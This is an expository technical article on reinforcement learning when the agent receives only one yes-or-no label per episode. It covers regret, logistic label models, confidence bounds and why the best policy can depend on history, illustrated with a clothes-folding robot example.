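# Reinforcement learning from one yes-or-no label per episode

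## The setting: one verdict at the end of each episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that responds to its actions. In the textbook version, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after every action. In a harder version, it receives only a single yes or no at the end of each attempt, or episode. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this version in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. They regard it as an extreme test case, but arguably closer to real applications than the textbook version.

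One example is a robot that has to fold a pile of clothes. There is no good way to decide how many points it should get for lifting a sleeve, but anyone can see afterwards whether the clothes are folded. Similarly, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) lists datasets that record only whether a proof was accepted or whether a patient recovered.

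Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained two-armed robots from one success label per episode. In the simplest task, success meant folding a T-shirt or a pair of shorts and stacking it in a corner of the table within 200 seconds. The arms take 50 commands a second, so an attempt that uses the full time contains 10,000 commands and receives one label. The training also used demonstrations and human corrections, and it penalised the robot for every step. The task definition in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) is closer to learning from verdicts alone, with a reward of 0 or 1 after each episode and success rate as the objective.

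### The protocol

A much simpler folding robot might take ten steps in every attempt. At each step, the *state* is how the shirt lies and where the grippers are. The robot picks an *action*, such as gripping a corner or folding a sleeve inward. Cloth slips, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps, here 10. One run of H steps is an *episode*, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H).

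A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number. A history-dependent policy can also depend on what happened earlier in the episode. When the verdict comes at the end of the episode, the best policy is sometimes history-dependent.

Learning then runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses a policy, using everything it has recorded so far.
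2. The environment supplies a starting state, drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
3. For H steps the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment moves to the next state.
4. The agent receives the label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The agent stores the trajectory with its label and goes back to the first step, until it has played N episodes.

At the start, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rule that produces the labels. It has to estimate the transition probabilities from the states it visits. The labeling rule can involve chance, since two inspectors may label the same shirt differently, and one inspector may label it differently on another day. Chatterji and colleagues assume that every trajectory has a hidden score and that the probability of a label of 1 rises with the score along an S-shaped curve, the logistic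 function.

The agent does see the trajectory, which matters a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Zhuo and co-authors (2026) that if an agent receives the total reward of an episode but no record of the states and actions that earned it, its losses grow exponentially with H in the worst case.

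### Regret

To say whether an agent learns, one needs a measure of how much it loses along the way. The value V of a policy is the probability that an episode played with it ends in a label of 1. Let V\* be the value of the best policy there is, and V₁, V₂, …, V_N the values of the policies that the agent actually plays. The *regret* after N episodes is the total shortfall:

R(N) = (V\* − V₁) + (V\* − V₂) + … + (V\* − V_N)

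In the folding task, regret is how many more shirts the best policy would be expected to fold than the robot. It is defined using probabilities rather than labels, so a bad policy adds to the regret even when it happens to get a 1. The agent cannot compute regret because it does not have V\*, but people can use it to analyse the algorithm.

Suppose the best policy folds the shirt 90% of the time. A robot that stays at 40% folds, on average, half a shirt fewer per episode, so its regret is 500 after a thousand episodes and 5,000 after ten thousand. Its regret grows in proportion to N, and it has learned nothing. Now suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most 15√N. That bound is about 474 after a thousand episodes, which is hardly better than 500. It is 1,500 after ten thousand episodes and 15,000 after a million, or 0.015 of a shirt per episode. Theorists call regret sublinear when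 it grows more slowly than N. The average shortfall R(N)/N then shrinks towards zero, and in this sense the agent learns. An agent with sublinear regret can still have bad episodes, as long as they become rare, and the guarantee may be uninformative for the first few thousand episodes if the constant in front is large.

Some researchers instead study how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound also limits this number, because if the agent picks one of its N past policies at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is exactly R(N)/N. With the bound of 15√N, an expected shortfall of 0.05 takes at most (15/0.05)² = 90,000 episodes.

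Here, a policy's value is its chance of success, so a good policy often gets a label of 1. Liu and colleagues also study binary labels, but they rate a policy by the expected sum of the hidden per-step rewards behind those labels. The two standards can favour different policies.

### Four kinds of feedback

The single label is one of several related kinds of feedback. The table compares the information each kind gives the agent about the same ten-step episode. In all four cases, the agent also sees the states and actions.

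| Feedback | What the agent receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step reward | Ten numbers, one for each step | Nothing, apart from noise in the numbers |
| Sum feedback | One number, whose mean is the sum of the ten hidden rewards | How the total divides among the steps |
| One binary label | One bit: success or failure | How close the attempt came, and which steps decided it |
| Pairwise preference | One bit for two episodes together: which was better | Whether either of them was any good |

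The ten per-step rewards carry more information than their total, since they can be added up but not recovered from the total alone. Preferences are harder to rank. Chatterji and colleagues call the binary label a weaker form of feedback than a preference. Ren and Xie describe preferences as the weaker form, and Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, also treat them as more limited information. The papers disagree less than it seems, because the last two compare preferences with a number whose mean is the total reward, not with a yes-or-no label.

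Some settings fall in between. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), the human gives one of several grades at the end of the episode. A grade on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. Liu and colleagues divide the episode into equal segments and give feedback on each. With one segment, the whole episode gets a single verdict, and with H segments, every step gets feedback.

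### Where the question came from

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) studied the setting in the second row of the table for practical reasons. A person asked to score every moment of a car's drive might refuse such a "Sisyphean" job, or do it too slowly to be useful. Users who have to rate each screen of an interface may lose patience and give lower ratings because they are annoyed at being asked.

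Sum feedback is manageable because the total is linear in the unknown rewards. If the robot grips the same corner from the same state three times in an episode, the total includes the reward for that action three times. Each episode therefore gives one noisy equation in S × A unknowns, and after enough varied episodes ordinary least squares estimates them well. Efroni and colleagues built algorithms on this and proved that the algorithms' regret grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

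A yes-or-no label breaks the linearity. Suppose a tidier sleeve adds the same amount to the hidden score of any attempt. On a borderline attempt, that may raise the chance of a "folded" label from 50% to 70%. On an attempt that would have passed anyway, it may raise the chance from 99% to 99.6%, a change too small to notice in the data. So the sleeve has no fixed effect on the chance of success, and no set of per-step rewards adds up to that chance. Efroni and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting later work on this kind of feedback, a noisy generalised linear model, in which a fixed curve turns a linear score into the expected feedback. They believed that their approach should carry over.

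In 2021, Chatterji and colleagues solved this open problem for labels whose probability follows a logistic curve, using an algorithm with sublinear regret. They left labels that follow other rules for future work.

### What makes it hard

A label carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If the agent's policy succeeds with probability p, the label carries −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average. This peaks at one bit when p is one half, and falls to 0.54 bits at one success in eight and 0.08 bits at one in a hundred. These figures are upper limits, because part of the apparent information is only the inspector's inconsistency. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and three other measures to argue that pass-or-fail labels give a language model the strongest training signal when about half of its attempts at a task succeed.

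With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰ = 2⁴⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies. An agent that had to identify one of them from labels alone would need at least 400 episodes, even if every label provided a full bit of information and it already knew the transition probabilities.

For language models the ratio looks far worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks where one attempt takes more than a million tokens (the word fragments that such models produce), so the label provides less than one bit per million tokens. Yet this kind of training keeps succeeding, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from that puzzle. The number of bits limits how much an agent can learn, but how much it needs to learn depends a good deal on what it could do beforehand.

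A single label also makes it hard to tell which step caused a failure. When the folding robot fails, the 0 covers all ten steps, though nine of them may have been right. Chen and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and note that it gets worse in long episodes, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome. If two trajectories differ only at step seven and one fails, that step is the likely cause, but cloth slips and inspectors are inconsistent, so matched pairs are rare and a single pair proves little. The agent has to spread the blame over many steps and narrow it down over many episodes. Even sum feedback, which is milder than a yes-or-no label, makes learning harder. Ren and Xie studied learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and found that replacing H separate rewards with one overall number worsens the learning guarantee by a factor of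 H, which no algorithm can avoid. Their hardest case has only two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the loss comes entirely from combining the rewards into one number.

The agent also has to find the informative labels, because it gets verdicts only on what it tries. Suppose a robot folds a shirt only if it takes the one right action out of four at each of ten steps, with no sign along the way that it is on track. Random play succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰) episodes, and every label is 0 until the first success. Efroni and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods, which shift the policy towards whatever came before a high total, can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H when exploration is hard. Zhu and colleagues face a similar problem in practice. They run eight attempts at each task and learn from the contrast between passes and failures, so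 they have to discard any group in which all eight get the same label. At a success rate of one in a hundred, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups.

A cleverer agent would not find the robot's ten-step combination any faster. Each failure rules out one sequence in a million and gives no information about the rest, so any search takes about half a million episodes on average. To learn faster, an agent must treat the verdict on one trajectory as evidence about similar ones, which requires an assumption about how labels arise.

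## How labels are modelled and how the score is estimated

### The logistic model

Written out, the assumption that Chatterji and colleagues make about labels is

P(y = 1 | τ) = μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here φ(τ) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describes the trajectory. The agent can compute the features itself, but it has to learn the vector w, which holds one weight per feature, from the labels. The score w·φ(τ) is the sum of each feature times its weight.

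The score is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of success. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of success, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of 4.6 means 99%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting score. On this scale, the tidier sleeve adds the same amount, about 0.85, whether it raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% or from 99% to 99.6%.

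The model also requires the length of w, ‖w‖, to be at most B, a number the agent knows in advance, and the length of φ(τ) to be at most 1. Every score therefore lies between −B and B. If B = 5, for example, every trajectory's chance of success is between about 0.7% and 99.3%.

### Two ways to describe a trajectory

The *direct* feature map has one entry for every combination of step, state and action, so d = SAH. An entry is 1 if the agent took that action in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. For a robot with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, d is 800, and each trajectory has ten entries equal to 1. The score is the sum of the ten matching weights, one per step, which act as hidden per-step rewards.

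A list with ten ones has length √10, or about 3.2, but features may have length at most 1. Dividing the features by √H and multiplying the weights by √H fixes this without changing the scores. It also increases B by a factor of √H, and a large B causes problems later.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list that counts how often the agent took each action in each state, regardless of the step. The list has only SA entries, 80 for this robot, but a grip in a given state must then be worth the same at step two as at step nine.

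A *reduced* map has fewer than SAH features, which a designer chooses. For a folded shirt, they might be the number of creases, the gap between the sleeves and the time taken. With three weights to learn instead of 800, the agent needs far fewer labels. These features can also depend on the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot flattened the shirt before folding anything. A sum of per-step weights can't express that unless the state already records it.

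With either map, the label on one trajectory is evidence about every other trajectory that shares its features. The task with one right action out of four at each of ten steps lacked such evidence. The direct map can represent even that task, but only with a very large B. Suppose the right sequence succeeds 99% of the time and any sequence with a single mistake succeeds 1% of the time. Each mistake must then lower the score by 9.2 points. These reductions add up, so ten mistakes lower the score by 92 points, to about −87, and B has to be at least 87. A moderate B excludes tasks like this one because it forces partial progress to show up in the labels.

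### What the labeller has to be like

The model depends on four assumptions. The features must be known in advance and include everything the labeller responds to. The log-odds of a yes must be linear in those features. The labeller must apply the same standard throughout, and the randomness in each label must be independent of earlier labels.

More data does not make up for a missing feature. Suppose the inspector rejects shirts with pulled threads, but the features leave threads out. A rough attempt and a gentle one then have the same features, so the model predicts the same chance of success for both. As labels accumulate, the agent becomes more certain of this prediction, which is wrong for both attempts. It may settle on a rough policy because its model can't distinguish rough from gentle.

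Linearity fails when one fault overrides everything else. For example, an inspector may reject every torn shirt, however neat the rest of it is. A linear model must give the tear a huge negative weight, which requires a large B. Otherwise, enough good folds can make up for the tear.

Linearity can also fail when each inspector's labels fit the model perfectly. If two inspectors share the work at random, and one adds 2 points to every score while the other subtracts 2, the average chance of success is 50% at a true score of 0, 74% at 2 and 94% at 4. The first two points then raise the log-odds by 1.05 and the next two by 1.69, which no single set of weights can reproduce. Adding a feature that records which inspector was on duty would fix this. Labels may also follow a curve other than the logistic.

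The assumption of a fixed standard looks the most doubtful for human labellers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing certain cells. For two episodes the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the same passable route, and workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from workers who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Ratings of the same step therefore depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. The workers rated single steps, but labels for whole episodes are probably affected too.

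Standards also change because people work out what they want while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this "criteria drift" among developers who gave thumbs up or down to the outputs of language models. Reading the outputs helped them refine their criteria, and their grades were inconsistent. An automated judge's standard can also change suddenly. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates two such changes in a language model that scores answers from 0 to 4. The first replaces the model with a smaller one under the same instructions. The second keeps the model but changes its instructions, including telling it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

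Drift is harmful because the agent pools all its labels to estimate one w. If the inspector grows stricter as the robot improves, the early labels make mediocre folds look better than the inspector would now judge them. A natural response is to give older labels less weight. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2020) analyses this approach for bandits, problems where each round consists of a single choice. In the paper's simulation, w jumped once, halfway through 8,000 rounds, and the algorithms that discounted old labels relied on roughly the latest 400 rounds. They did worse than the others before the jump and much better after it. Forgetting also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Without extra assumptions, the bound on regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. The guarantee is also less suited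 to a standard that rises gradually with the robot's skill than to one that jumps a few times.

The assumption that labels are independent is also wrong, though by less. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied sequences of yes-or-no decisions by professionals. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just approved one. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, comparing pitches in the same place, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. The most likely explanation is that people expect short sequences to alternate more than chance sequences do, though the paper could not rule out that each case simply looks worse after a good one.

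Near a 50% chance of success, 3.3 points is only 0.13 on the log-odds scale, which is small compared with the two inspectors above. This shift does not average out if the robot mostly succeeds, because most attempts then follow a pass. The mathematics requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the average label for a trajectory equals μ(w·φ(τ)), which is slightly weaker than full independence. The agent can therefore use earlier labels to choose its next attempt, but the labeller must not let them influence the next label.

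### Fitting the weights

To estimate w, the agent looks for the weights that make the recorded labels least surprising. Write φ_q and y_q for the features and label of episode q. The estimate ŵ minimises the regularised cross-entropy loss

L(w) = −Σ_q [ y_q ln μ(w·φ_q) + (1 − y_q) ln(1 − μ(w·φ_q)) ] + ½‖w‖²

where the sum runs over all past episodes. Each label adds minus the logarithm of the probability that w gave it. If w gave an attempt a 90% chance, a success adds 0.11 and a failure adds 2.30. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, an agent that had seen only successes would push its weights towards infinity, since every increase would make the record a little less surprising. The loss is strictly convex, which means that it has a single lowest point, and standard numerical methods find it.

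At that lowest point the slope of the loss is zero, which gives

Σ_q (y_q − μ(ŵ·φ_q)) φ_q = ŵ

With the direct map (before rescaling), this equation means that an action's weight equals the number of successes among the episodes that include that action at the same step and from the same state, minus the number that the fitted model predicts for those episodes. For example, the robot might grip the left sleeve at step three from a particular state in 100 episodes, 60 of which succeed. If the other steps already account for 60 successes, the grip gets a weight of zero. The method therefore divides one label among ten steps by crediting each action only with success that the rest of the trajectory does not explain.

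The method cannot separate the effects of actions that always occur together. If the robot either grips the sleeve and smooths the collar or does neither in every episode, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, and the penalty splits it equally between them. To learn which action matters, the robot has to try one without the other.

### How much a label reveals about the score

Some labels say much more about the score than others. Suppose the agent could repeat one trajectory n times and wanted to estimate its log-odds from the labels. For large n, the standard error of the estimate is about

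1/√(n p(1−p))

where p is the trajectory's chance of success. A standard error of 0.25 therefore takes 16/(p(1−p)) labels. That is 64 labels at p = 0.5, about 178 at p = 0.9 and about 1,616 at p = 0.99. The last figure becomes less mysterious if one counts failures. Among 1,616 attempts at 99%, about 16 fail, and among the 16,016 attempts needed at 99.9%, again about 16 fail. When success is nearly certain, almost all the information comes from the failures, and the agent has to wait for them.

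The quantity p(1−p) measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the score, unlike bits, which measure how unpredictable the label is. At p = 0.99, a label carries about a twelfth of the bits of a fair coin flip, but only a twenty-fifth of the information about the log-odds.

The same flatness makes errors in the score less harmful. At p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.25 in the log-odds is about 6 percentage points of success. At p = 0.99, it is a quarter of a point. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) argues that w is hard to learn where the curve is flat, but that this should add little regret there. Poor estimates of w can still do harm elsewhere. A robot that passes 99% of the time learns very slowly how much a tidy sleeve adds to the score, and on a harder shirt that knowledge might decide whether it passes.

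### The flatness constant κ

The quantity p(1−p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, μ′(z), at the trajectory's score z. Chatterji and colleagues summarise the worst case in one number:

κ = the largest value of 1/μ′(w·φ(τ)) over all trajectories τ and all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B

κ is the number of labels the agent needs on the least informative trajectory to estimate that trajectory's log-odds with a standard error of 1. The maximum is taken over every w that B allows, not just the true one, so if a designer sets B too high out of caution, κ is large even when every real attempt has close to a 50% chance of a yes label.

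Since 1/μ′(z) = 2 + exp(z) + exp(−z) and scores lie between −B and B, κ is at most 2 + exp(B) + exp(−B). κ equals this bound whenever some trajectory has a feature vector of length 1, as every trajectory does under the rescaled direct map.

| B | Chance of success at a score of B | κ when some features have length 1 | exp(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
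| 5 | 99.3% | 150.4 | 148.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 22,026 |

Chatterji and colleagues write that κ ≤ exp(B). As the table shows, this is not literally true, since κ is never less than 4. The bound κ ≤ 4 exp(B) always holds, and the extra factor of 4 does not change their growth rates. Faury and colleagues state a lower bound, that κ is at least the exponential of the largest true score in absolute value. In their example of online advertising, κ is around 1,000 if one viewer in a thousand clicks. For long episodes, κ can grow exponentially with H.

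### The confidence bound

An estimate is of little use to the agent without some idea of how wrong it might be. Chatterji and colleagues adapt a result of Russac and colleagues to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all trajectories and all N episodes at once:

|μ(w·φ(τ)) − μ(ŵ·φ(τ))| ≤ √κ · β · ‖φ(τ)‖ in the Σ⁻¹ norm

The left side is the error in the predicted chance of success. On the right, Σ is the *design matrix*, a d × d table of what the agent has tried so far:

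Σ = κI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

with one term φ_qφ_qᵀ for each past episode. I is the identity matrix, and κI is the starting value before any data. The Σ⁻¹ norm of φ is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), which measures how unfamiliar a trajectory is. If the agent has played one trajectory n times, with features of length 1 and nothing else on record, the norm for that trajectory is 1/√(κ + n), and it shrinks as the repeats accumulate.

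For a trajectory with new features, the bound may not shrink at all. Suppose the grip and the collar-smoothing are the only two features, and the robot has done both together n times. For an attempt with the grip alone, the squared norm is ½/(κ + n) + ½/κ. The second term does not depend on n, so the bound correctly reflects that the robot has never tested the grip by itself. An optimistic agent can use the bound as a bonus for trying such untested behaviour.

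The factor √κ appears because Σ gives every trajectory full weight, even though some labels may carry very little information. A more accurate version of Σ would multiply each φ_qφ_qᵀ by the slope μ′ at that trajectory's score. The agent does not know the scores, so the proof replaces every slope with the smallest possible value, 1/κ. This is pessimistic when most attempts are borderline.

The remaining factor, β, sets how wide the interval must be to hold with the required confidence:

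β = (1 + B + ρ√(1 + B) + ρ²)^(3/2), with ρ = d ln(4 + 4t/d) + 2 ln(N/δ) + ½

where t is the current episode. It grows roughly as the cube of the number of features, and it is huge. With ten features, B = 2, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, β is about 1.3 million by the end. An error in a probability can never exceed 1, so at this scale the bound carries no information. Its value lies in the proof, where what matters is that the width shrinks at the right rate.

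Part of the excess comes from Chatterji and colleagues' choice to fix the strength of the penalty on large weights at 1. Russac and colleagues let it grow as d times the logarithm of the number of rounds, and β then grows only as the square root of that quantity. In the example, this reduces β from 1.3 million to about 160. Even then, the bound would guarantee the estimate of a trajectory's chance of success to within 0.1 only after more than 20 million repeats, while counting successes does about as well after a hundred. In their simulations, Russac and colleagues divided the exploration bonuses of all the algorithms by five to speed up learning.

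An agent that rarely repeats a trajectory cannot rely on counting labels, and the counts would be misleading if the agent uses earlier labels to choose what to try next. The usual error bars for logistic regression assume that the inputs were fixed beforehand. The bound here allows for adaptive choices, as do the confidence sets in *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025), which also cover feedback with any value between 0 and 1.

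### Why the estimate needs no projection

Before Russac and colleagues, proofs of this kind required an estimate of length at most B. The minimiser ŵ can be longer, because the penalty discourages large weights but does not forbid them. In the simulations of Russac and colleagues, it was too long in several hundred of the 8,000 rounds. The standard remedy, which Filippi and co-authors introduced in 2010, was to project ŵ back by searching all vectors of length at most B for the one whose predictions on past data were closest to those of ŵ, in a suitably weighted sense. This search is not convex and can have many local minima, and no known efficient method always finds the best one. An alternative was to begin with enough rounds of random play to keep ŵ within bounds, but the number of rounds needed typically grows as κ², which means about a million in the advertising example.

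Russac and colleagues removed the need for either by using the logistic curve's *self-concordance*, which means that the rate at which its slope changes is never larger than the slope itself, |μ″| ≤ μ′. The average slope between the true and estimated scores is therefore at least the slope at the true score divided by one plus the distance between them. This bound holds whether the estimate lies inside or outside the allowed ball. The distance is the error to be bounded, so the error appears on both sides of the resulting inequality. Isolating it requires solving a quadratic equation, and the ρ² in β comes from that step. Chatterji and colleagues could therefore use the ŵ from the convex minimisation without modifying it.

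*A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) also avoids the hard search, in a different way. It minimises the loss without a penalty over vectors of length at most B, which is still a convex problem. The confidence set then contains every such vector w whose loss is within a certain margin of the minimum. With ten features, B = 2, 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is about 103. It depends on B only through a logarithm and does not contain κ, because the loss already accounts for how much each label reveals.

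## Why the best policy can depend on the past

Even if the agent has seen enough labels to know every weight, and also knows the transition probabilities, the best policy may not be a Markov policy. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the score is a plain sum of per-step weights, because the logistic function is not linear.

### A safe fold and a risky fold

Suppose each attempt starts with one sleeve already folded, and the fold is equally likely to be smooth or creased. A smooth sleeve adds 2 points to the score and a creased one subtracts 2. The robot's first move folds the body of the shirt over the sleeve and hides it. The state records only what the camera shows, so it is now the same for both starts. The robot can then fold the collar in a safe way, which adds 0, or in a risky way, which is equally likely to add 2 or subtract 2.

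After a smooth start, the safe fold leaves the score at 2 and succeeds with probability μ(2) = 0.881. The risky fold leaves the score at 4 or 0, so it succeeds with probability (0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741. After a creased start, the success probability is μ(−2) = 0.119 for the safe fold and (0.5 + 0.018)/2 = 0.259 for the risky fold.

| Policy | Success after a smooth start | Success after a creased start | Success overall | Expected score |
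|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always risky | 0.741 | 0.259 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safe after a smooth start, risky after a crease | 0.881 | 0.259 | 0.57 | 0 |

A Markov policy must take the risk with the same probability after either start. Always taking it and never taking it both succeed 50% of the time, so any mixture of the two does as well. The history-dependent policy succeeds 57% of the time with the same weights, transitions and expected score.

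The best policy can depend on the past because the chance of success is a logistic function of the score. From a score of 2, gaining two points raises the chance of success by 0.10, while losing two lowers it by 0.38. From a score of −2, gaining two points raises it by 0.38, while losing two lowers it by 0.10. An even chance of gaining or losing two points is therefore bad for a robot that is ahead and good for one that is behind, much as a football team that is losing late in a match has reason to attack.

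The benefit of using the past depends on where the scores lie on the curve. If every 2 in the example were 0.5, the history-dependent policy would succeed only 50.3% of the time, because the curve is almost straight over that short range. If the 2s were replaced with very large numbers, its success rate would approach 62.5%.

History also matters less when all the scores are far below zero or all are far above it. Far below zero, μ(z) is close to exp(z), so a bad start multiplies every later plan's chance of success by about the same factor and does not change which plan is best. If all the scores in the example were six points lower, the risky fold would be better after either start. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) discusses the known special case of exponential functions of the total reward. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an agent can maximise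 such a function without keeping a record of the past.

### Success or score

Du and colleagues also assume logistic labels, but their agent has a different goal. It maximises the expected sum of the hidden per-step rewards, which it infers from the labels. Under this score objective, the three policies in the table are equally good.

A Markov policy is always enough for the score objective. At any point, the expected total is the reward collected so far plus the expected future reward. The agent cannot change the reward already collected, and the expected future reward depends on the past only through the current state. This is a standard textbook result; *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, states that an optimal Markov policy exists when both transitions and rewards are Markovian. The success objective cannot be split this way because μ applies to the whole sum.

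Maximising the expected score can also make success less likely. Suppose the risky fold adds 1.5 or subtracts 2.5, which lowers the score by half a point on average. Always playing safe then maximises the expected score, and the robot succeeds 50% of the time. But after a creased start, taking the risk still raises the chance of success from 0.119 to 0.194. A policy that takes the risk only in that case succeeds 54% of the time, although its expected score is −0.25.

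Research on agents with several goals makes a similar distinction. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes two ways to use a utility function. The first applies the function to each episode's total and averages the results, which suits tasks where every episode has to turn out well. The second averages the totals and then applies the function to that average, which suits tasks where only the balance over many episodes matters. With μ as the utility function, the first method gives the success objective. The second gives the score objective, because μ is increasing and so ranks policies in the same order as their expected scores.

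The case for the success objective is that people often want exactly what the label measures, such as a proof that is completely correct. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers a process of 100 steps that all have to be correct. If each step is independently correct 99% of the time, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the whole process succeeds only about 37% of the time. Maximizing the expected number of correct steps can also favor a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that makes exactly one mistake in every attempt gets 99 steps right but never succeeds, while one that makes no mistakes in half its attempts and ten in the rest averages 95 correct steps and succeeds half the time.

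The case for the score objective is that many labels are opinions about something that comes in degrees. Du and colleagues mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on stretches of a car's drive. A passenger would rather have a rough ride than a crash, though both get a thumbs-down. After a rough start, a thumbs-down is likely anyway, so an agent that maximises thumbs-ups may risk the passenger's safety. An agent that maximises the score would not, provided a crash lowers the score a lot.

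But the score objective treats the log-odds of approval as a measure of value. An extra point counts as much on a ride that is almost sure of approval as on a borderline one, and the labels don't show whether the passenger values rides this way. If the true curve is not logistic, the same approval rates correspond to different scores, and the ranking of policies can change. Counting labels is enough to check a success rate but not an expected score, which also depends on the assumed curve. The success objective therefore seems the better default when the label records the outcome people care about. When quality comes in degrees, the score objective is closer to what the labeller wants, though asking for a grade would be better still.

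Du and colleagues note that the difference in goals also prevents a direct comparison between their regret results and those of Chatterji and colleagues. This matters when reading lower bounds for long episodes.

### Adding the running score to the state

The better policy in the example does not have to remember the whole attempt. It needs one number, the sum of the weights so far, called the running score. Write w_h(s, a) for the weight of action a in state s at step h. The running score z starts at 0 and changes by

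z_{h+1} = z_h + w_h(s_h, a_h)

If we treat the pair (s_h, z_h) as the state, the transitions are Markov, because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The reward is 0 until the end of the episode and then μ(z_{H+1}), which depends only on the final pair. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair and the step. In the example, that policy plays safe when the running score is 2 and takes the risk when it is −2.

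*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the agent can do just as well if it remembers only the current state and the running score. The proof starts with any history-dependent policy and calculates, for each pair of state and running score, how often that policy chooses each action, averaged over all the histories that lead to the pair. A new policy then picks actions at random with those frequencies, based only on the pair. By induction over the steps, it reaches every pair exactly as often as the original policy did. The final scores therefore have the same distribution, so the chance of success is the same.

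The reward can also be spread over the episode instead of given at the end. If the agent receives μ(z_{h+1}) − μ(z_h) at each step, the rewards add up to μ(z_{H+1}) − ½, which ranks policies in the same way. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this general approach for objectives that are not sums of rewards. Its method adds a summary of past rewards to the state and defines new rewards whose total equals the objective. The paper also includes a random two-step problem in which the best action depends on the reward already received. Earlier methods, which leave out the summary, fail on this problem.

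The success objective is an expected utility, meaning that the agent maximises the average of some function of its total reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a range of examples that dynamic programming, which plans backwards from the last step, can solve when episodes have a fixed length and later rewards count in full. The running score can take a huge number of values, so Chatterji and colleagues round it to a grid in their own dynamic program.

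Some problems do not need the extra number. Vamplew and Foale list environments without any randomness, where the agent always arrives in a given state with the same total, and environments where nothing is added to the total until the final step. Language models are another exception. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the question plus all the text written so far, so a policy that looks only at the current state already sees the whole history.

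In other problems, a running sum is not enough. If the inspector cares whether the robot flattened the shirt before folding anything, the agent has to remember whether it did. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) considers rewards that depend on the entire history and concludes that the general case is too complex to be practical. It focuses on rewards that a machine with a finite number of memory states can track. The flattening rule fits this description because the agent needs only one extra bit of memory to track it.

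This fix has a practical drawback, which Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. An agent that acts on its accumulated reward still needs to know that reward after training ends. The folding robot never receives per-step rewards, so it has to keep its estimated weights and use them to compute the running score from what it sees and does.

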